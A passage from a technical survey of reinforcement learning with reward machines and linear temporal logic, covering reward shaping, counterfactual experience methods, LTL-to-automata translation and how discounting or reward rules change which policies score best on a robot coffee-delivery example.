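For example, waiting without coffee earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that the minus sign encourages progress through the machine, but this is hard to see from the individual rewards. Fetching coffee earns less than walking about without it, and breaking a decoration earns a large immediate reward. They acknowledge this last reward, which arises because the theory requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

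The optimal policy still doesn't change, because shaping adds 0.9 to the value of every policy and so preserves their order. Breaking a decoration on the first move is now worth 0.9, and wandering forever without coffee is worth 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. The four-move route through the coffee machine is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 2 = 1.629, which is its old value of 0.729 plus 0.9.

The Q-learning update helps explain why the minus sign might speed up learning. If Φ is added to a shaped learner's estimates, the sums change exactly as an unshaped learner's estimates would, so a shaped learner whose estimates start at 2 behaves like an unshaped one whose estimates start at 2 + Φ. In the journal paper's grid experiments, all estimates start at 2, which is far above the highest possible return for the coffee errand and makes untried actions look attractive. With Φ = −v, the effective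 starting values are 1.1 for u₀ and 1.0 for u₁. These are much closer to the true values, so the agent spends less time correcting them.

If the estimates started at 0, the minus sign would lower them to −0.9 and −1.0. Any harmless action the robot tried would look better than the untried ones, which would discourage exploration. The plus sign would raise them to 0.9 and 1.0 and encourage exploration. The right sign depends partly on the starting estimates, at least for Q-learning with a table.

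*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), which trains agents from images, instead uses the plus sign, so the potential rises towards completion. It also uses a smaller discount factor for the machine than for the environment, because one machine transition usually takes many moves. With a machine discount of 0.5, its formula gives v(u₁) = 0.5 and v(u₀) = 0.25. If γ is still 0.9 in the environment, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2 for fetching coffee and −0.025 for waiting without it, so it favours progress. The full method also estimates how close the agent is to the next transition, and Parac and Ardon report that this denser reward speeds up learning without changing final performance.

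### Experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in several domains. The baseline also received the machine state, so lack of memory cannot explain its worse results.

| Domain | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid | Four tasks learned together, 60 runs; the joint coffee and mail task alone, 60 runs | CRM best; HRM faster at first, but settled on worse policies |
| Crafting grid | Ten tasks, 10 random maps with 6 runs each | Same pattern, with the baseline much further behind |
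| Moving coloured balls | Ten tasks, 10 random maps with 2 runs each | CRM best |
| Simulated cheetah, laps between two points | 20 runs | CRM averaged 9 laps, HRM about 6 |
| Simulated cheetah, run to a distant point | 20 runs | HRM arrived in under 90 steps; CRM was unreliable |

In the grid and ball domains, the score was the average reward per step, scaled so that the best policy gets 1. Discounted return would exaggerate how far HRM falls short of the best policy. If HRM takes 104 steps for a task that the best policy finishes in 100, it scores 0.96 on average reward but only 0.66 on discounted return with γ = 0.9.

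The two cheetah tasks favor different methods. On the lap task, the robot may reach point A while it is supposed to be heading for B, and CRM uses that experience to learn how to reach A. HRM's options run at full speed to the next point and overshoot it, while CRM learns to slow down before turning. The baseline, DDPG alone, did no better than a random policy even after 30 million steps. The second task has a chain of intermediate points but gives its reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Replaying early moves in other machine states does not uncover that reward, so CRM helps little. HRM gets a bonus at every point, and since the points lie on the way to the goal, optimizing only for the next one does almost no harm.

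Shaping helped the baseline and CRM in the two grid domains but made HRM worse in the office, and the researchers could not determine why. In the ball world, where neural networks replaced the table, shaping made every method worse when the agents learned all ten tasks together. Camacho and colleagues had already found, with 30 runs per domain, that shaping improved QRM in both grids but not in the ball world. The minus sign may have contributed, because a neural network's initial outputs are usually close to zero, but neither paper tests this explanation.

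CRM and HRM need fewer moves to learn, but they usually need more computation per move. On the four office tasks, average running time rose from 2.9 seconds for the baseline to 32.1 for CRM and 38.6 for HRM. On the ten ball tasks, it rose from 3.1 hours to 23.4 for CRM and 37.1 for HRM. The extra time comes from updating every machine state of every task after each move, and parallel hardware can reduce it. On the cheetah tasks, where the machines are small and the agent learns one task at a time, the running times were similar.

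Another group's recent comparison, in *T4NMTD* (Miao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It tested QRM and HRM on eight tasks, with 10 runs per task and automata of 5 to 26 states. QRM succeeded in every run on one task, in 16 per cent of runs on another, and in none on the other six. HRM succeeded in at most 40 per cent of runs on any task. Miao and colleagues attribute the poor results to inaccurate counterfactual experiences, but those experiences are exact when the labels are correct and the environment state is complete. Difficulties in training the neural networks, or too little training, seem more likely causes.

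Miao and colleagues' own method succeeded in every run on all eight tasks. It groups transitions by the proposition they involve and trains one sub-policy for each group. To counter myopia, a sub-policy that finishes its part takes the value of the resulting state from the next sub-policy. In the coffee example, the sub-policy for fetching coffee would learn that using the farther coffee machine leaves the agent closer to the office. Removing this link between sub-policies lowered performance on all the tasks.

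### Machines that allow every plan

CRM is guaranteed to converge only to the best policy for the machine it is given, so if that machine forces a slow order of subtasks, CRM converges to the best policy within that order. The machines in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* remove this restriction by allowing every partially ordered plan for a goal.

The designer first describes high-level actions by their preconditions and effects. In the crafting game, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or from wood and grass at a toolshed. A planning algorithm finds both recipes. In each, the agent can collect the two materials in either order, so the resulting reward machine accepts four sequences. The machine gives a reward of −1 for every transition until the agent reaches the goal, and 0 for the transition that reaches it.

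*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* proves that an optimal policy for this machine earns at least as much reward as one for a machine built from a single partially ordered plan, which earns at least as much as one for a machine built from a single fixed sequence. This holds because each machine allows everything that the narrower one allows. The policy is the fastest for the goal only if the designer's description covers the events on the best route. For example, if the designer forgets grass, the machine cannot include the rope bridge.

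The tests covered three tasks on ten maps of 41 × 41 cells, with 10 million training steps per agent. Agents with the permissive machine earned higher rewards but learned more slowly, especially on the task with the most plans. On one map for that task, which requires either gold or a gem, the permissive agent and an agent trained on the gem plan both finished in 60 steps. An agent trained on the rope-bridge plan took 63, and one trained on the iron-bridge plan could not complete the task. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of high-level actions, so the method suits tasks with few such actions.

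### Learning from fewer moves

Several newer methods build on CRM. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines it with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed run as a successful attempt at whatever state the agent reached. With a four-state automaton, one real run yields eight artificial ones, four from CRM and four from hindsight. *About Time* extends counterfactual experiences to machines with clocks by also varying the clock values and waiting times. It reports consistently higher returns with counterfactual experiences than without them.

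Theoretical work usually measures the benefit of such methods by regret, the total reward that an agent loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) proves an upper bound on regret whose leading term grows as √(HOAT), where H is the length of a run, O the number of environment states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, this term does not depend on the number of machine states. If an algorithm treated the product MDP as an ordinary MDP, a bound of the same form would have the number of product states in place of O. With 26 machine states, its leading term would be about five times as large. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) also uses the machine's structure to obtain better guarantees than existing baselines, in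 a setting where the agent observes the machine state but does not know the machine's rules.

These methods all speed up learning on the tasks an agent trains on, but none by itself lets the agent carry out a task absent from training. CRM can learn many tasks at once because it has all their machines during training, but a new machine has states the agent has never trained on. A designer can run stored moves through the new machine, as Parac and Ardon do when they reuse one set of recorded runs for several tasks. This avoids collecting new experience, but the agent still needs more training. The sub-policies of Miao and colleagues partly carry over. When the task changed within the same domain, agents that kept their old sub-policies learned more than 2.67 times as fast as agents that started from scratch, but they still had to train on the new task before they could complete it reliably.

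## Linear temporal logic and its translation into automata

The designer of a reward machine has to list its states and transitions. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer instead writes a formula that states a condition on the whole trace, and software computes the states. A trace either satisfies the formula or does not, and attaching numerical rewards is a separate step.

### Syntax and meaning

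LTL adds two operators about time, X ("next") and U ("until"), to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or). Vaezipoor and colleagues give the standard meaning over an infinite trace σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i:

- a proposition p holds at step i if p is in σᵢ;
- ¬φ holds if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both parts do;
- X φ holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1;
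- φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Two abbreviations are more common in practice than the basic operators. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬φ.

| Formula | Plain reading | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X c: the robot reaches the coffee machine on the next step |
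| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F c: the robot reaches the coffee machine sooner or later |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬d: the robot never steps on a decoration |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | (¬d) U c: the robot reaches the coffee machine and breaks nothing on the way |

U requires ψ to happen eventually. A weaker version, W, also allows φ to hold for ever without ψ.

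With d for decoration, c for coffee and o for office, the errand becomes

(¬d) U (c ∧ ((¬d) U o))

The robot must avoid decorations until a step with coffee, and from that step on it must avoid them until it reaches the office. This is almost the same task as the reward machine's, but U restricts only the steps before its goal. A robot with coffee that entered an office cell containing a decoration would therefore satisfy the formula, while the machine would reject the run. A cell with both a coffee machine and an office would satisfy the formula in one step, while the machine would still require a later step in an office. The grid has no such cells, so the formula and the machine accept the same runs there. On a map with such cells, the designer could replace the goal o with o ∧ ¬d and put X before the inner "until".

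The formula also places no constraints on what happens after delivery. The similar formula F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d requires the robot to avoid decorations forever, so the robot can still violate it at any time after delivering the coffee.

### What a finite run can settle

Every real run is finite, so it matters how much of an infinite trace one must see to know whether it satisfies a formula. Manna and Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into seven classes in 1987. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes the three most restricted classes. The table lists them alongside a typical formula that belongs to none of the three.

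| Class | What a finite run can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | Everything, within a known number of steps | ¬d ∧ X ¬d: no decoration at this step or the next |
| Guarantee, or co-safe | It can confirm any success | F c |
| Safety | It can expose any violation | G ¬d |
| Outside all three | For some formulas, nothing | G F a: the robot visits A infinitely often |

No finite run is enough to determine whether G F a, which requires the robot to visit A infinitely often, holds. A robot that has visited A a million times may never return, and one that has never been there may later start visiting repeatedly.

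The errand is a guarantee formula. Delivery proves that it is satisfied, and a broken decoration proves that it is violated. A robot that wanders forever without breaking anything also violates it, but no finite part of that trace proves the violation. Adding a deadline, such as delivery within 100 steps, makes the task finitary. Plain LTL is clumsy for expressing such time limits. Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" needs a conjunction of 100 terms.

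The classes also limit what a learning algorithm can guarantee. Yang and colleagues consider algorithms that must find a nearly optimal policy with a chosen probability, in any environment, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the required accuracy. They prove that such algorithms exist only for finitary formulas, which excludes even "eventually reach the goal". Suppose one of two actions leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise both leave the agent where it is. Until the agent has seen one of these rare moves, it can only guess which action is right. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, it needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples when p is 0.01 and about 16,000 when p is 0.0001, and the agent does not know p. The theorem concerns the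 worst environment, so agents may still be able to learn the errand in an ordinary office.

### LTL on finite traces

LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL but evaluates formulas over finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines F φ to mean that φ holds at some step up to and including the last, and G φ to mean that φ holds at every such step. X φ requires a next step to exist, so at the last step X ¬d is false and ¬X d is true, although the two are equivalent in ordinary LTL.

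Every finished run either satisfies or violates an LTLf formula. If time runs out before the robot completes its errand, the errand formula is false, whereas in ordinary LTL its truth would still be undetermined. The LTLf result alone therefore does not distinguish a robot that ran out of time from one that broke a vase.

Some formulas lose their usual meaning on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi show that G F a and F G a then both mean that a holds at the last step. If a designer writes "visit A infinitely often" for a patrol robot and evaluates it with LTLf, the robot only has to finish at A. Formulas that combine G and F indirectly keep a useful meaning. For example, G(m → F o), where m stands for mail and o for the office, requires a visit to the office at or after every step with mail.

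Unlike reward machines, LTLf cannot express whether an event has occurred an even or odd number of times. De Giacomo and Vardi's LDLf adds regular expressions, which make it as expressive as finite automata, and checking whether a formula is satisfiable remains in the same complexity class as for LTLf.

### Progression

An agent that is halfway through a task needs to know what remains. Progression supplies this by rewriting the formula after every step. Vaezipoor and colleagues take the rules from Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), where σ is the set of propositions true at the present step:

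- prog(σ, p) = true if p is in σ, and false otherwise
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ)
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ)
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The last rule splits "until" into two cases: either the goal ψ is met now, or φ holds now and the whole obligation carries over to the next step. These rules imply that F φ becomes prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ, and G φ becomes prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ.

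Let R be the second half of the errand, (¬d) U o, and let T be the whole errand, (¬d) U (c ∧ R). The rules give

prog(σ, T) = (prog(σ, c) ∧ prog(σ, R)) ∨ (prog(σ, ¬d) ∧ T)

and three kinds of step then work out as follows:

- **Empty step:** (false ∧ R) ∨ (true ∧ T) = T. Nothing has changed.
- **Coffee step:** (true ∧ R) ∨ (true ∧ T) = R ∨ T.
- **Decoration step:** (false ∧ false) ∨ (false ∧ T) = false. The robot has failed for good.

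The coffee step gives R ∨ T, which is equivalent to R because any trace that satisfies T avoids decorations all the way to the office and so satisfies R too. From R, an empty step gives R again, an office step gives true, and a decoration step gives false.

Software may not detect this equivalence. Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, explain that full equivalence is difficult to determine, so their translation merges only formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic. R and T are unrelated symbols in propositional logic, so R ∨ T stays as it is. Here the only effect is a longer label, but with larger formulas a missed equivalence can leave duplicate states in the automaton.

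Progression keeps all the information about the past that the task requires, because a trace satisfies the original formula exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies the progressed one. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy based on the environment state and the current formula can do as well as one based on the entire history.

Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018) point out in *One Theorem to Rule Them All* that progressing a formula always leaves a combination, by "and" and "or", of parts of the original. Different tasks can therefore leave the same remainder. "Coffee, then office" and "mail, then office" both become (¬d) U o once the robot has fetched the item, whereas the corresponding states in two reward machines may have unrelated names. A policy that receives the formula as input can in principle treat the second half of an unseen errand as a task it has already learned.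 Whether a neural network does so depends on how it encodes the formula and how it is trained.

### Finite automata for finite tasks

Progression also gives a way to build an automaton. The software starts with the formula as the only state and progresses it through every possible set of propositions. Each new result becomes a new state, and the software repeats the procedure until nothing new appears. For the errand, it finds four states:

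| Formula | Reward-machine state | Next formula |
|---|---|---|
| T | u₀ | R after coffee, false after a decoration, otherwise T |
| R | u₁ | true after the office, false after a decoration, otherwise R |
| true | terminal, success | true |
| false | terminal, failure | false |

The table assumes at most one proposition per step, as on the office grid. Translating the formula thus produces the same memory that the designer of the reward machine wrote by hand.

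An automaton also needs accepting states. For a guarantee formula, the accepting state is "true". For a safety formula such as G ¬d, every state except "false" is accepting. For LTLf, the accepting states are the ones where the run may stop.

Only the accepting states distinguish U from W, because progression rewrites both operators in the same way. If the designer replaces both U's in the errand with W's, the transitions stay the same, but R and T become accepting states. A robot that wanders forever without breaking anything then satisfies the task.

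### Büchi automata for endless tasks

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading the trace. Acceptance cannot depend on the automaton's final state because an infinite trace has no last step.

Progression alone is not enough to check a patrol task such as G F a, because the formula never becomes true or false. It returns to G F a after a visit to A and becomes F a ∧ G F a after any other step. Esparza and colleagues' construction progresses the smaller formula F a until it becomes true, then starts again from F a. If "true" is the accepting state, the automaton visits it infinitely often exactly when the robot keeps returning to A.

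This automaton is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the true propositions determine the next state. Some LTL formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, such as F G green, which requires the robot to eventually reach a green area and stay there forever. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces that satisfy this formula. After enough green steps, it would have to enter an accepting state. If the robot then left the green area for one step and returned for long enough, the automaton would have to enter an accepting state again. Repeating this forever gives a trace that leaves the green area infinitely often but also visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton would wrongly accept it.

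A nondeterministic automaton can guess when the final stay begins, but unrestricted guessing is a problem in an MDP because the right guess may depend on chance events that have not yet happened. The usual compromise is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) traces to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who needed automata for checking whether a random system satisfies a formula with probability 1. Such an automaton has an initial part with no accepting states and a deterministic part that contains all of them. Once it enters the deterministic part, it cannot leave.

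In the version that Jackermeier and colleagues use, the automaton can cross from one part to the other only by a jump transition, which changes its state without reading a step of the trace. Their example is F red ∨ F G green, which requires the agent to visit red at least once or eventually stay on green forever. No place is both red and green.

| Automaton state | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Start | The agent waits, jumps to "seek red", or jumps to "stay green" |
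| Seek red | A visit to red leads to "done" |
| Done (accepting) | The automaton stays here for ever |
| Stay green (accepting) | Green keeps the automaton here; any other step means failure |

The agent chooses the jump as an additional action. It can jump to "seek red" immediately, but it should jump to "stay green" only once it has reached the green area, because a single step outside that area after the jump makes the run fail. The automaton doesn't have to detect when the final stay has begun, because the agent marks this by jumping, and the deterministic part then checks that the agent remains in the green area.

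Esparza and colleagues extend this idea to all of LTL. Their automaton guesses which "eventually" parts of the formula will hold infinitely often, which "always" parts will hold permanently from some point on, and when that point has been reached. The deterministic part then checks these guesses.

### How large the automata become

In the worst case, the automaton is far larger than the formula. Esparza and colleagues give an upper limit of 2^(2^n) different progressed formulas for a formula with n parts, not counting parts that are conjunctions or disjunctions. The errand has five such parts (T, R, ¬d, c and o), so the limit is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, but the actual number is four.

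| Translation | Worst-case growth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LTL to a nondeterministic Büchi automaton | Exponential | Esparza and colleagues |
| LTL to a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton | Double exponential | Esparza and colleagues |
| Safety, guarantee or LTLf formula to a deterministic finite automaton | Double exponential | Camacho and colleagues |

*From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* reports a matching lower bound for the limit-deterministic case, so no general translation can avoid double-exponential growth. But the same paper cites a single-exponential translation for one fragment of LTL.

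The number of progressed formulas can also grow quickly for common tasks. The formula F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ, which requires n visits in any order, has 2ⁿ of them, the same growth that occurs in reward machines with unordered subtasks. LTL shortens what the designer writes, but the agent may still face a very large number of stages.

Lidell and Piterman's translation builds states only when a run reaches them, which avoids constructing states that are never used. It also accepts past operators, such as "once" and "since", while keeping the optimal double-exponential bound. Past operators add no expressive power to LTL, but they can make some formulas exponentially shorter. They also suit rewards, which depend on what has already happened.

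### When an LTL task becomes a reward machine

Camacho and colleagues give a general method for building a reward machine from formulas that can be translated into deterministic finite automata. The designer lists pairs of a reward and a formula, such as 1 for coffee delivery and 3 for mail delivery. Software translates each formula into an automaton and runs all the automata in parallel, so their state counts multiply as they do for parallel reward machines. After each step, the machine adds up the rewards for all automata that are in an accepting state.

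Once the robot has delivered the coffee, every continuation of the trace also satisfies the errand formula, so a machine built this way would give a reward of 1 again at each later step unless the run ended. To reward only the first delivery, Camacho and colleagues' LTLf formula adds the condition that, after fetching coffee, the robot may be in the office only at the final step of the trace.

The method does not cover G F a over infinite traces, because no finite run can show whether the formula holds. A reward machine could still give a small reward for every visit to A, but the policy with the highest reward may then differ from the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

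*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examines when the two policies agree. With discounted rewards, they can differ even for "eventually b". Suppose one route reaches the goal on the first move with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while another reaches it with certainty on the tenth. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the risky route has an expected return of 0.9 and the safe one 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, even though the safe route is more likely to satisfy the formula. A higher γ fixes this example, but Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine gives the right policy for every set of transition probabilities.

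Average reward per step over an endless run works better. Alur and colleagues show that reward machines with this objective preserve the best policies for simple "eventually" and "always" tasks. For "infinitely often b", however, no machine that reads only propositions works in every environment. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to b, a route that succeeds with probability 0.9 and then visits b at every step averages 0.9. A route that is certain to visit b every tenth step averages only 0.1, although it satisfies the formula with probability 1. They prove that every such machine has a similar weakness.

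They left open whether a machine designed for a particular environment's states, actions and labels could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can for every LTL formula, without knowledge of the transition probabilities, as long as the objective is average reward and the rewards can use the machine's finite memory. The machine is less portable than the formula, since a change in the environment's states or labels may require a new translation.

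## From satisfying a formula to earning a reward

A formula is true or false of a whole trace, but a learning algorithm needs a numerical reward at every step. Every LTL formula can be translated into an average-reward objective, but most agents learn from discounted rewards and use much simpler translation rules. The choice of rule affects which policy the agent learns, even for the same formula.

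### The simplest rule

Vaezipoor and colleagues progress the formula after every step. The agent gets +1 if the formula becomes true, −1 if it becomes false and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the first nonzero reward. On the coffee errand, the robot gets +1 for delivering and −1 for breaking a decoration. If time runs out before it does either, it gets 0.

The size of the −1 penalty can change which policy has the highest return. Suppose the only way to the office runs past a vase, and the robot knocks it over with probability 0.6. Trying is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 before discounting, and standing still is worth 0. The policy with the highest return therefore never sets out, while the policy most likely to satisfy the formula tries and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1, trying would be worth 0.1 and the robot would go. A designer who cares about the vase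 may well prefer the cautious robot, but the reward rule adds a relative weighting of deliveries and broken vases that the formula does not contain.

The rule also works better for some classes of formulas than for others. A safety formula such as G ¬d never becomes true in finite time, so the agent can only receive 0 or −1. The patrol formula G F a (visit A infinitely often) never becomes true or false in finite time, so the agent receives 0 whatever it does. Vaezipoor and colleagues mention one workaround, which is to give a reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million.

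### What discounting does to the preferred policy

As the previous section showed, discounting can favour a risky short route over a safe long one. With the discount factor of 0.94 from Vaezipoor and colleagues' grid world, a route that succeeds after 5 steps with probability 0.9 is worth about 0.66 if failures count as 0, while a route that is certain to succeed after 20 steps is worth about 0.29.

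A penalty of −1 for failure, also given after 5 steps, lowers the short route's value only to about 0.59. The long route has the higher value when γ is above roughly 0.993 without the penalty, or 0.985 with it. These thresholds depend on the lengths of the routes and the chance of failure, which the designer usually doesn't know before training.

Discounting distorts safety formulas in the opposite direction, by shrinking the penalty for late failures. Suppose one policy breaks a decoration on the first step with probability 0.1 and never breaks one afterwards, while another is certain to break one after 50 steps. With γ = 0.94, the first policy is worth −0.1 and the second −0.94⁵⁰, or about −0.045, so the agent prefers the second policy even though it always violates the formula.

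Alur and colleagues use the same weakness to prove that no discounted reward machine gives the right policy for every set of transition probabilities. They make the transitions towards the goal so unlikely that a policy certain to reach it takes a very long time, and its discounted return falls below that of a policy that may fail. They point out that the proof does not rely on the machine being finite, so even a reward with unlimited memory of the run would have the same problem.

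### Endless tasks

For an endless task, the agent works in the product of the environment and a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often. Several early methods gave a reward of 1 for every visit to an accepting state and discounted future rewards. Hahn and colleagues showed in 2019 that the resulting policy is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

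Three invented policies show what goes wrong:

- The gambler reaches, with probability 0.6, a place where it visits an accepting state at every step for ever. Otherwise it never visits one.
- The plodder is certain to visit an accepting state now and at every tenth step after that.
- The quitter visits an accepting state at every step, but after each visit it has a 0.001 chance of leaving for good.

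The gambler satisfies the formula with probability 0.6, the plodder with probability 1 and the quitter with probability 0. With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.9, the gambler earns 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, the plodder earns 1 / (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 1.5, and the quitter earns the most, 9.9. Raising the discount factor does not put the plodder ahead of the gambler. At γ = 0.999 the gambler earns 600 and the plodder about 100, because the return still depends on how often the agent visits, while the formula requires only that the visits never stop.

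Alur and colleagues describe a fix by Hahn and colleagues that replaces these rewards with a chance of reaching a special final state. Each time the agent visits an accepting state, the simulation moves it to the final state with a small probability 1 − λ, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of ever getting there. An agent that visits accepting states infinitely often is certain to reach the final state eventually, however long it waits between visits. The gambler's value is therefore 0.6 and the plodder's is 1.

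The quitter is harder to deal with. At λ = 0.99 it wins the lottery before leaving with probability 0.91, so an agent choosing between it and the gambler would choose the quitter. At λ = 0.9999 this probability falls to 0.09, and the gambler correctly ranks higher. Hahn and colleagues proved that every finite environment has some threshold above which the best policy for the lottery is also the best for the formula. But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, in this example the 0.001, which the agent would have to estimate from experience. In practice, designers set λ to a large default value. A large λ also makes the reward rare, since at 0.9999 the agent visits accepting states 10,000 times on average before it wins.

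Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) reward every visit to an accepting state, but use two discount factors. In an accepting state the agent receives 1 − γ₁ and discounts the future by γ₁. Everywhere else it receives nothing and discounts by γ₂, which is closer to 1. An agent that is always in an accepting state then has a return of exactly 1, so the gambler's value is again 0.6. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, the plodder's value is about 0.92, but if γ₂ were also 0.99 it would be only 0.10. The quitter gets 0.91, just as in the lottery with λ = 0.99. As with λ, the remedy is to set both discount factors close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown probabilities.

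Eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the discount only at visits to accepting states, so the time between visits does not reduce the return. Alur and colleagues describe an earlier scheme of the same kind.

| Reward rule | Gambler | Plodder | Quitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 per visit, γ = 0.9 | 6 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
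| Lottery, λ = 0.99 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Lottery, λ = 0.9999 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9999 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Eventual discounting, γ = 0.9 | 6 | 10 | 9.9 |

Eventual discounting ranks the plodder first even with γ = 0.9, but the quitter's value is so close that a learner with slightly wrong estimates could easily confuse the two. Eventual discounting also doesn't reward speed, so a patrol robot that returns to A every ten steps has the same value as one that returns every ten thousand.

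### Average reward without restarts

Most of these methods restart the environment from time to time during training, even though the task never ends. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) let the agent learn in one uninterrupted run and maximise its average reward per step. They argue that discounting suits such tasks badly because approximating long-run behaviour well requires a discount factor very close to 1, which makes most learning algorithms slow and unstable.

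As the previous section showed, average reward can favor a route that might fail but visits its target often over a reliable, slower one. Kazemi and colleagues avoid this by restricting both the environment and the formula. In their basic setting, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, so no route risks a dead end. The formula must be an absolute liveness property, which means that a satisfying trace still satisfies it after any finite prefix is added. Under these restrictions, the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula is either 0 or 1.

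The product with the automaton can disrupt this arrangement, because it can have dead ends even if the office has none. If the automaton has a state it can never leave, the product gets stuck there too. Kazemi and colleagues therefore build a reward machine that keeps every part of the product reachable. Their agents reliably learned optimal policies in single uninterrupted runs, including on problems where earlier approaches failed because the product had dead ends. The method can also handle a second objective, such as minimizing energy use among the policies that satisfy the formula.

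The restriction excludes many formulas. G F a qualifies, but G ¬d does not, because one broken decoration at the start would violate it for ever. A designer can substitute F G ¬d, which requires the robot to eventually stop breaking decorations, but the robot could still satisfy this formula after breaking any finite number of them.

### Learning without a discount

The lottery turns every LTL task into a reachability problem, in which the agent maximises the probability of reaching a target. An algorithm that learns reachability without discounting would therefore avoid the distortions for short errands and provide part of what is missing for endless tasks. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) gives such an algorithm. It is ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1, fixed values of 1 at target states and 0 at other terminal states, and no other rewards. On the two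 routes above, its estimates approach 0.9 and 1, whatever the routes' lengths.

Dropping the discount is easy, but it is hard to justify. If a robot has coffee and can avoid every vase, every cell has a value of 1 because the robot can reach the office from all of them. Walking in circles then looks as good as walking to the office. Wrong estimates can also persist. If two neighbouring cells both have an estimate of 0.7, an update based on a move from one to the other leaves the estimate at 0.7, even if it is wrong. With a discount, such errors shrink at every update.

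Chang and Bansal therefore assume that, apart from terminal states, the environment has no region where the agent can stay forever. In the proof, the expected time until the run ends then takes the place of the discount factor, and the agent does not need to know this time. The office violates the assumption because the robot can move back and forth between two empty cells indefinitely. A standard procedure merges each such region into a single state, but using it requires knowing which moves are possible, though not how likely they are.

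According to Chang and Bansal, earlier algorithms with a comparable guarantee had to estimate every transition probability. The errand has 216 product states and four actions, so a full table of those probabilities has 186,624 entries, while a table of action values has 864. On a standard set of verification benchmarks, the version of their algorithm that replays each run backwards found the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method. Replaying backwards helps because the result at the end of a run can reach the starting state in one pass, instead of moving back one state per run.

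Two other papers address the same problem. Palasamudram and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, also give an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy, and aim for stronger guarantees than convergence alone. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) covers guarantee formulas such as the errand. It proves that its method stops at an optimal policy after finitely many improvements if each improvement is exact.

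### What no learner can guarantee

Convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee how good the policy will be when training stops. Yang and colleagues ruled out the stronger guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), for all but finitary formulas. Under a PAC guarantee, the learned policy is within a tolerance ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that can be set without knowing the transition probabilities.

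Their proof builds on the choice described earlier, in which one action leads from a starting state g to a goal h with probability p, and the other leads to a trap q with the same probability. The task is F h. A second environment swaps the two actions. An agent is certain to reach h if it always picks the right action, and to end up in q if it always picks the wrong one.

Suppose p is 0.000001 and the agent takes N = 10,000 samples. The probability that it ever sees a move out of g is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of training runs, it has 10,000 records of staying in g, which are equally likely in both environments, so it can only guess which action is right. Its chance of learning the right action is therefore at most about 50.5 per cent in at least one of the two environments. By the bound in the previous section, reducing the risk of learning the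 wrong action to 10 per cent would take at least 1.6 million samples.

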